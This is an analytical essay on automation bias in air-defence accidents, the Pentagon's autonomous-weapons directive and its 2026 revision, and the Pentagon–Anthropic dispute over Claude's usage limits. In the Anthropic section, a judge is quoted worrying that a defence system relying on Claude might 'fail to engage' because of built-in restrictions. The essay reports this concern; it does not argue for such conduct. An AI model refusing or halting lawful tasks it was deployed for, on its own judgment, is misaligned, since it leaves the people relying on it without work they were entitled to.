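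The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's attitude. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley had heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of this kind of automation. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

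An operator on the loop spends most of the time watching a system that works. A general writing to Hawley's laboratory after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens. When something does happen, the operator has to work out what is going on before deciding whether to intervene, and may run out of time. Long periods without errors make this worse, because the operator learns that checking is a waste of effort.

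Hawley therefore thinks that having a poorly trained crew supervise an automated system is equivalent to having no crew. He wants operators to practise on difficult cases in which the computer is wrong, and to stay in the job long enough to become experts. After 2003, the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But by his 2017 account, it had not made the training much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script.

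He gave his warning in 1992, so the diagnosis is not just hindsight, and the later tests suggest that the problem continued after the war. But the shootdowns are weaker evidence of a general human bias. The Army had told these crews to trust the computer, so they may simply have been obeying. Accident histories also leave out the occasions when a sceptical operator prevented a mistake. A better test would be to show comparable crews the same misleading tracks, with and without the computer's classification, and compare how often they fired.

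Adding human approval also created a risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot may engage, took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can often arrive before a battery gets that permission. No more missiles came during the campaign, so the restriction did no harm. If Iraq had known about it and still had missiles, it would have had more reason to expect them to get through, which would have weakened deterrence by denial.

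### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in Iran's territorial waters. Iran Air Flight 655 took off late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. It climbed steadily along a commercial air corridor, and its transponder sent a civilian code. According to Montgomery, sailors in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, wrongly associated a military code with the flight.

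The crew called the aircraft on distress channels and got no reply. They concluded that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, though the ship's own records showed it climbing the whole time. The captain, who was still directing the fight with the speedboats, relied on his team's reports and approved the launch. All 290 people on board the airliner died.

The Vincennes's Aegis system recorded the correct data, but the crew misread it, overlooking it in favour of what they expected to see. Automation bias would have led them to accept the data. They believed they were already under attack, and intelligence reports had been giving dire warnings for weeks. The Navy's investigator also mentioned the memory of the Stark, which Iraqi missiles had hit the year before.

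The crew of the frigate USS Sides, which was 18 nautical miles away and had a less advanced radar, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. They were not in a gun battle, which must have made the identification easier. Their captain, David Carlson, later said that the flight had met none of the criteria for a threat. He thought that officers who concentrated on warnings and ignored the ordinary traffic that still crossed the Gulf every day could begin to see threats that did not exist.

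Aegis had the correct altitude, but the Vincennes's officers called out a different one to their captain. Designers share the responsibility for such an error if a frightened crew can easily get the wrong answer from correct data. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to the way the military buys and develops software. It quotes a Navy review that criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators. That review concerned a different accident, the fatal collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017.

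The Vincennes is also the case that matters most for escalation, because the dead were not American or allied. After the Tornado was lost, American and British investigators shared evidence openly, but Iran had no such access to evidence about the Vincennes. It knew that an American cruiser had entered its waters, fired on its boats and then shot down its airliner. The United States called this a mistake made in self-defence, but an American captain had approved the shot, which made the attack look more deliberate. If an automatic system had fired, the United States could have blamed a malfunction, although Iran might not have believed that either.

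### The Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had struck back sooner than the crew expected. During the fighting, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Several American jets were meanwhile returning to the carrier.

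The Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes the first jet's crew watching a missile rise from the cruiser and turn towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later, a second missile turned towards the other F/A-18. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

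Much of the equipment that could have prevented the mistake was not working properly:

- The ship's IFF system, which should have recognised the jets, had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out several times in the preceding hours and days.
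- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- The radar aircraft overhead also had problems with its radar.

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen. Investigators concluded that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. They found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy removed him from command about a month later.

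Other people had better information. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a military lawyer with the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the group had taken for an enemy cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order. People on the cruiser had either not heard or ignored earlier calls to cease fire.

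The published accounts do not make clear whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles, so the Gettysburg incident is hard to classify as one kind of failure. Faulty equipment contributed to the wrong identification, and the captain then approved the shots without establishing what he was shooting at. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only human and organisational causes, such as poor joint training and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, which suggests it does not regard this as one crew's failure.

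The crews of the Gettysburg and the Patriot battery made a similar inference from a missing signal. A missile does not answer an IFF signal, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and a ship with a broken receiver would not detect a reply. A crew that does not know its equipment has failed will take the missing reply as evidence that the target is a missile.

### Would more automation have helped?

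Montgomery thinks 290 people might have survived if the crew of the Vincennes had relied on the ship's combat system. She argues more broadly that policymakers overestimate human judgement when they expect a person to catch a machine's errors. Hawley is much more pessimistic about automation but accepts that defending against a saturation attack requires it.

The Vincennes crew should certainly have relied on the computer's altitude data. But if the computer had also decided whether to fire, the result would have depended on the rules the crew had given it. The table shows what each system would probably have done without human approval, and what a person would have needed to prevent the mistake.

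| Aircraft | If the system had decided by itself | What a person needed in order to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Fired, because the aircraft met its criteria for a missile | A little more time and a link to headquarters |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Fired, as it did once a launcher was ready | Awareness that the batteries were in automatic mode |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Held fire if its rules required a dive, but perhaps fired if they required only a missing friendly reply | A look at the recorded altitude |
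| F/A-18, 2024 | Probably fired, if its rules relied on the missing IFF reply | Knowledge that the IFF system was not working |

By this count, automatic fire would have helped in at most one of the four accidents, and only with the right rules. Four cases are not enough to establish whether automatic fire would be better overall, because nobody has counted how often it would have saved a ship or a battery. But they show that people and machines fail in different ways, which is a reason to use each to check the other.

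How much the crew's review reduces mistaken firings depends on whether the crew and the computer make their mistakes independently. Suppose each misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and the system fires only when both call an aircraft hostile. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same friendly aircraft once in 10,000 cases. If the crew relies on the same missing reply as the computer, both may be wrong in nearly one case in 100, and the crew would then catch almost none of the computer's errors.

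The Vincennes shootdown is a stronger argument for software that warns against firing than for software that fires on its own. An alarm showing that the supposed attacker was climbing and sending a civilian code would have given the captain information he lacked and left the decision with him. But a false alarm may make a captain hesitate and lose the ship, a risk that is easier to accept in peacetime than during a mass missile attack.

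### Approving targets that software proposes

The same problem arises when software suggests targets for an attack. The officers who review its suggestions are usually in less immediate danger than an air defence crew, and they may have hours to decide, whereas a Patriot crew had a minute. The pressure on them comes instead from the number of targets they have to review.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, of which 50 are wrong, and 20 officers working 12-hour shifts review them, spending about 14 minutes on each. If the officers catch 80 percent of the errors, they approve ten wrong targets. If they have learned to trust the software and catch only 20 percent, they approve 40. Both cases have a human in the loop, and so would a review by only two officers, who would have less than a minute and a half for each target.

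In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects to the term itself because it sets no minimum standard for what the person must do and draws attention away from earlier human choices, such as the design of the software. He wants the Defense Department to require meaningful human control over the whole process, and argues that its rules leave a gap where AI helps to develop targets before anyone selects a weapon. A bomb aimed at a building that an officer approved as a target is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even if the officer accepted the software's assessment of what was inside without checking it.

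The same standard should apply to American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. An assurance that a person approved every target would not show how long that person had to decide, what independent evidence they looked at or how often they rejected a suggestion. The use of an AI tool in the campaign would not show that the tool had chosen any particular target. A strike can also hit the wrong building because an analyst misread a photograph or a database was years out of date. Attributing a strike to AI would require an official inquiry into that strike, or comparable evidence about it.

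## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and their revision in 2026

Directive 3000.09 sets the conditions under which the US armed forces may build, buy and use weapons that choose their own targets. The current version, issued by the Department of Defense in January 2023, applies to existing weapons such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as well as to future drones. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or mines, although mines also attack without a person making the decision at the time. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days.

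### Human judgment and testing

The directive's central rule calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never defines "appropriate", so more specific requirements determine most of what the rule means. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. They also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

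These requirements address the kind of confusion that contributed to the second Patriot shootdown and to the Gettysburg's mistake. But the Gettysburg fired almost two years after the 2023 directive took effect, so requiring good design evidently does not fix the problems in equipment already at sea.

The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and, after a software change, check that critical safety features still work. If a weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. The armed services must watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for further tests. Patriot needed such monitoring in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

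This testing should give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but the directive sets no numerical threshold. Suppose officials wanted to be 95 percent confident that a weapon mistakes fewer than one harmless object in 1,000 for a target. If the probability of a mistake in each trial is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 trials, so the weapon would have to pass that many without a mistake. Showing with the same confidence that it makes fewer than one mistake in 41,000, roughly the number of coalition sorties in Patriot's 2003 campaign, would take about 123,000 trials without a mistake.

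Nobody can run that many live tests. Simulations can run that many, but they contain only the situations somebody thought to include, and the Tornado's unnoticed transponder failure might not have been one of them.

The directive allows for some mistakes. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. For the most novel weapons, senior officials decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

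### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary responsible for buying and maintaining equipment must approve it before the armed forces can put it into service.

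The earlier review looks mostly at designs and plans. Officials check that the weapon can finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and that its targeting method accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the later review, developers need test results from realistic conditions, training for operators, a full legal review and a system for noticing when conditions change.

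An approval covers little more than the weapon and use that officials examined. A weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's likely countermeasures do. A drone approved to search for warships on the open sea would presumably need new approval before it could search for missile launchers along a populated coast.

Software updates make this rule harder to apply. If engineers retrain a drone's target recognition every week, each version may differ only slightly from the last, but after a year the drone may recognise different objects than it did in its tests. The directive does not specify how much change is substantial.

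In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The 2012 version of the directive did not let such a waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. Read literally, the 2023 version lets a waiver excuse senior officials from checking that the legal review was done, but still requires the legal review itself.

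The directive does not require the department to publish these decisions. Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons have gone through the review, how many failed it or whether anyone has used the waiver.

### Which weapons skip the review

Senior approval is not needed for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, or for autonomous systems that attack equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming a radar. The remaining exemptions are for supervised defences, and the main one fits ship defences almost exactly. The table compares that exemption's conditions with Phalanx and with an imaginary drone that patrols a strait and attacks landing craft.

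| Condition for the exemption | Phalanx in automatic mode | Patrolling drone |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can intervene and stop it | Yes, though there may be only seconds to do so | Only while its radio link works |
| It selects equipment as targets | Yes, incoming missiles | Yes, though the landing craft are full of soldiers |
| It provides local defence | Yes, within a mile or so of the ship | No, it goes out to search |
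| It intercepts a sudden or mass attack | Yes | Doubtful, because a fleet may take hours to cross |
| It defends a base or vehicle with people present | Yes, the ship and its crew | No |

The match suggests that officials wrote the exemption around defences the armed forces already had. They had good reason to, because these weapons had been in use for decades and a captain under missile attack cannot wait for three officials in Washington. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the normal military purchasing process.

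But the directive does not define "local" either. The word clearly fits a gun that reaches about a mile, and less clearly a long-range Aegis interceptor. The exemption also covers a supervised Patriot battery defending a base, even though Patriots killed three British and American airmen in 2003.

Restricting the exemption to equipment does not keep people safe either. A crewed aircraft appears to count as equipment, because the weapon selects the aircraft, not the people inside. An automatic defence that mistook an airliner for an attacker could therefore kill hundreds of people without breaking the rule on what it may select.

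### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| People as targets | The exemption for supervised defences does not cover "selecting humans as targets" | The exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment |
| What exempt defences may protect | Crewed bases, and crewed vehicles or ships that carry the defence on board | Also lets networked weapons located elsewhere do the defending, and adds uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
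| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not choose new targets when its link fails | No equivalent sentence, but a weapon with any autonomous mode is no longer exempt as semi-autonomous |
| Limits on an engagement | The time the commander intended | The time and the geographic area the commander intended |

The wording on human targets changed, but neither version forbids a weapon that picks out people. Under both, such a weapon falls outside the exemption and needs senior approval.

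The change on lost communications is also smaller than it looks. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone, which attacks only the targets its operator selects, could not be designed to start choosing its own when jamming cut the radio link. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed that way has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior approval. Its developers could have asked for approval of an autonomous weapon under the old version too. Still, the old sentence gave engineers a clear rule for what a drone should do when it lost contact and its commander could no longer correct it.

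Adding uncrewed craft matters more. The exemption for their defence requires supervision and limits the targets to equipment, but it leaves out the words "local" and "time-critical or saturation attacks". Suppose an armed drone boat escorts an unarmed one near a rival's coast, and a patrol boat approaches slowly to tow the unarmed one away. Software on the escort could select the patrol boat and open fire while an operator watched from hundreds of miles away, even if no senior official had reviewed the weapon.

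The exemption covers only how a weapon is approved, so the rules of engagement might well still forbid that shot. But the escort could kill the patrol boat's crew to protect uncrewed drone boats. And unlike a Phalanx crew, the operator is far from both the traffic and the danger.

The added limit on geographic area, by contrast, tightens the rules. A long-range weapon can stay within its time limit and still go somewhere its commander never intended, and the 2012 text had no rule on this.

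### A rule that bans no type of weapon

Officials could approve a weapon that hunts people, a drone that nobody can call back or a swarm that searches an entire sea, if they judged that it met the requirements. The directive is also department policy, so the defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

The directive's limits serve legal, safety and command purposes. The law of war requires people who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The directive holds everyone who authorises or operates a weapon to those duties, even when software selects the target. Its tests and controls are meant to prevent unintended attacks, including those caused by hacking or enemy decoys. Its limits on how long and where a weapon can operate should keep it acting as its commander intends.

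Keeping weapons within their commander's intentions matters most for escalation. A president who wants to confine a conflict to one stretch of water needs weapons that stay there. A lawful and technically perfect attack can still widen a war if it happens in the wrong place or after the two governments have agreed to stop fighting.

Human Rights Watch wants a ban rather than a review. It argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012), published in the same month as the directive's first version, that software could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It also feared that no one could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon. It has since campaigned for a treaty that requires meaningful human control, a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgment by officials of the department that wants the weapon.

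Defenders of the directive reply that the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer planning an attack on a building has time to approve each target, but a sailor defending a ship against incoming missiles may not. Horowitz's point that people don't constantly supervise guided missiles supports this view, since few people want to ban such missiles.

That is a good argument against requiring approval of every shot, but a weaker one against meaningful human control, which could consist of firm limits on a weapon's targets, area and time. The 2023 text already contains a version of the limits on area and time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a machine may ever select people as targets and who checks the Pentagon's judgment. Human Rights Watch has the better case on who should check it, since the Pentagon does not share the results of its reviews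 with outsiders.

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The United States has argued in the talks that the existing law of war covers them. The treaty's members scheduled a review conference for late 2026. A ban adopted there could not have bound the United States by early December, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states accept it.

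### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried to impose a stricter limit on the Pentagon than the directive does. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025. That September, the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

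In January 2026, Hegseth set out plans for an "AI-first" military and directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion in the case, describes what followed. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the "any lawful use" language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and an order three days later required Claude's removal within 180 days.

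The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued on CNBC in November that most companies in the department's supply chain develop weapons, so software they cannot use for that work is a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of the interview, he described Anthropic's terms as forbidding weapons development and battlefield management. That description is much broader than the two restrictions in the petition. Bot Mutiny's summary of the court opinion also includes only those two, which supports Anthropic's account of what was in dispute when the talks failed.

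Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV reports that Amodei also wants humans to make the final decision to use force. In court, the company argues that the government punished it for expressing these views and misused a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have so far split over the designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with it, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

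The majority accepted that limits built into Claude could endanger an operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Such a failure could kill people, just as a mistaken shot could. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its version of Claude after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

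Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not fit an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on November 18 the government urged the full appeals court to refuse. By November 20 the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a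 court rules otherwise, the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work.

Neither ruling decides whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful. The two sides may not differ much about current practice, because the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not choose or strike targets by itself. They disagree about who can change that practice. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the main limit would be the directive, which the defense secretary can rewrite, whereas he would need Anthropic's consent to change its terms.

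Michael's role shows how much the system relies on internal checks. He has been the department's leading public critic of Anthropic's limits, and his office is one of three that must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. He is also responsible for getting new technology into service, which gives him reasons to approve weapons, and outsiders cannot check the reasons for his decisions. His support for wider use of AI does not mean that he would approve an unsafe weapon.

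### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the military made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on how commanders choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the document in June, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

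The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, though it does not supply any. It tells commanders not to depend too much on AI output without human oversight, and they remain responsible for an attack's effects whatever tools they use. It says AI should help with checking as well as speed, by comparing information about a target from several sources. That might catch an outdated map or database, unless the sources all repeat the same error.

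A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx autonomously selects and strikes targets in automatic mode, but the official may not have counted its rule-based computer as AI, or its shots as critical operational decisions.

The new chapter describes a future the military expects but does not authorise any weapon. A drone that initiated attacks under human monitoring would still need senior review under the directive unless it fitted an exemption. The doctrine is better evidence of what military planners want than of what their forces can already do. It does suggest that planners thought they might have to give up human approval of each target even before the White House ordered any change to the directive.

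### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the department's rule on human judgment.

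The memorandum's general policy could support either looser or stricter rules in the update. It criticizes earlier administrations for slowing AI down with bureaucracy, which might be an argument for weakening the senior review. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A strict reading of that definition would rule out a missile that searches for targets beyond radio contact. Under a looser reading, engineers could meet the requirement by studying the results of one attack and correcting the software before the next.

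Another provision deals with the problem that Anthropic's restrictions raised. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can make exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. Observers largely see the memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, as a response to the Anthropic case. It makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

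Such a change would remove an outside veto over lawful uses of AI, but it would also remove a source of caution independent of the Pentagon. Whether that makes mistakes more likely depends on how well the department's own checks work. The memorandum helps somewhat by calling for standard methods of testing AI across the national security agencies and for a test range, although the range depends on funding. It also replaces a national security memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

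Meanwhile, Hegseth has been shortening approvals for defences against drones, which often have to work as quickly as a ship's gun. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo he signed on September 28, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

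The memo tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay along with the danger of using the weapon. That is sensible for a base under drone attack. But a reviewer who must justify every refusal, with no similar demand for approvals, may learn to approve doubtful cases. The department has said that the memo does not change the rules on when forces may use these defences.

The 90-day deadline for the new directive passed on September 3. No revised version appears to have been made public by December 4, 2026, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest published rule. The department may have missed the deadline, or issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

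Just Security argues for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them. Its example of the swarm and the scattered tanks shows why clearer definitions would help. A bigger question is whether the update will extend the exemptions again, as the 2023 version did for uncrewed craft. Extending them from defending drones to searching for the forces that threaten those drones would let weapons that are much more mobile into service without senior review. The officers setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command would then wait for fewer approvals. Their schedule is already tight because the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, according to Vincent.

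Secrecy about the new rules would also affect deterrence. A rival government that can read the directive knows that an American drone should break off an attack when it cannot stay within its commander's limits, even if the government cannot be sure that the drone will. Without a published rule, the government would have to guess from how American weapons behave, and a cautious rival commander might assume that any nearby drone could attack without further orders. Fearing this, the rival commander might keep ships away from the drone or shoot it down first.

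## Weapons that move and search for targets: from the Tomahawk anti-ship missile to drone fleets

Sailors work beside a Phalanx and can switch it off by hand, even if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, consider this physical control perhaps the most important feature of the supervised defences already in service. Nobody can switch off a missile by hand when it is 300 kilometres away. The crew that fired it also cannot see what is around it, and the target ship has had time to move.

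### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The Tomahawk, famous for attacking buildings, began as a weapon against ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the US Navy, started the programme in the early 1970s. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, the anti-ship version entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, carried a 1,000-pound warhead, and had a range of several hundred miles.

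A radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a ship of similar height beyond roughly 40 kilometres. A crew firing at a more distant ship therefore relied on a report from an aircraft or some other source. According to the missile directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile then flew in the general direction of the target and began to weave from side to side some distance from the ship's expected position. A receiver searched for enemy radar signals, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship once it had detected one.

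The missile had to search because the target kept moving. A ship travelling at speed v could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)² at time t after its position is reported. The table compares the Tomahawk with the Harpoon, a shorter-range anti-ship missile that entered service in 1977 with a range of about 30 miles. It assumes that the target moves at 30 knots and both missiles fly at 900 kilometres an hour.

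| | Harpoon fired from 48 km | Tomahawk fired from 400 km | Tomahawk fired from 400 km on a report 30 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the report | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 57 minutes |
| How far the ship may have moved | 3 km | 25 km | 52 km |
| Area in which it could be | 28 km² | 1,900 km² | 8,600 km² |

In this example, the Tomahawk flies about eight times as far as the Harpoon but has to search an area about 70 times as large. A freighter or a fishing boat could easily be in that area too.

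The Harpoon and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile used very similar radar guidance. A crew could fire a Harpoon at a particular ship and expect it to hit that ship or nothing, but a Tomahawk might attack a ship that nobody had chosen. Scharre and Horowitz point out that searching weapons differ from homing missiles in how long they fly and how much area they cover, and need not have better sensors or cleverer software.

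Some analysts count the anti-ship Tomahawk among weapons that select their own targets. That is debatable, because crews normally fired it at a ship that someone had already reported. Under today's Directive 3000.09, it could count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics made it likely that the seeker would find only the chosen ship. A crew might manage that in an empty stretch of the Atlantic but hardly in the crowded Persian Gulf, so the missile's classification could depend on where it was fired.

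The Navy removed the Tomahawk anti-ship missile from service in the 1990s. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the fleet of the time could not reliably identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and the missile flew so slowly that a fast ship could be far from its reported position by the time the missile arrived. These shortcomings would also have made the missile dangerous in a crisis. If it had sunk a neutral freighter, the crew that fired it might not have learned of the mistake for hours, and the freighter's government would have known only that an American missile had hit the ship.

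The land-attack Tomahawk avoided the problem because buildings don't move, so a person could choose one and give the missile its location. A later version, the Block IV, has a satellite link that lets operators see a picture from the missile's camera, keep the missile circling near a possible target and redirect it in flight. This gave the Navy a way to keep people in control of a distant missile, but it depends on a radio link.

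### Harpy and the American weapons that never followed it

Israel's Harpy, a weapon that attacks radars, can stay in the air long enough to search for them. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the American HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. If no radar is transmitting in front of it, it runs out of fuel and crashes. A pilot therefore has to know of a particular radar before firing. Harpy flies at up to 185 kilometres an hour and can travel 500 kilometres, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to look for a radar that nobody has yet found.

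A radar crew may escape a HARM by switching off their radar for five minutes, but a Harpy circling overhead could force them to keep it off for hours, leaving their missiles without radar to guide them.

A pilot cannot supervise a HARM after launch either. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that the radar the missile finds might be on top of a school or a hospital. But the pilot has judged that a particular radar is a legitimate target, while whoever launches a Harpy has judged only that radars of a certain kind, somewhere in a large area, are legitimate targets.

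Harpy can identify targets more easily than the Tomahawk could, because a military radar broadcasts a distinctive signal, whereas it is hard to tell who owns a ship from the radar echo off its hull. But several countries may operate the same model of radar, so a Harpy used near a border could destroy one that belonged to a country outside the war.

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering weapon in service that chose its own targets. Israel had sold Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The United States had experimented with a similar anti-radar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, and with LOCAAS, which was supposed to find tanks, but deployed neither. It had also retired its encapsulated torpedo mines, which wait on the seabed and release a homing torpedo when a ship passes. Russia and China still had such mines.

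American designers did let weapons search over smaller areas. CNAS (2021), from the Washington research institute where Scharre worked, describes an Army missile designed to carry six small anti-tank weapons up to 190 miles. Each would have searched for its own armoured vehicle, but only after the missile released them over a concentration of vehicles that a person had selected. The weapons could therefore travel far but choose targets only within that group, as long as the vehicles were still there when the missile arrived.

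### What current American systems can do

The newer systems have more capable software, but so far people seem to have kept the choice of target.

The **Switchblade 600** is a small attack drone made by AeroVironment. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing their radio link. Operators still piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive.

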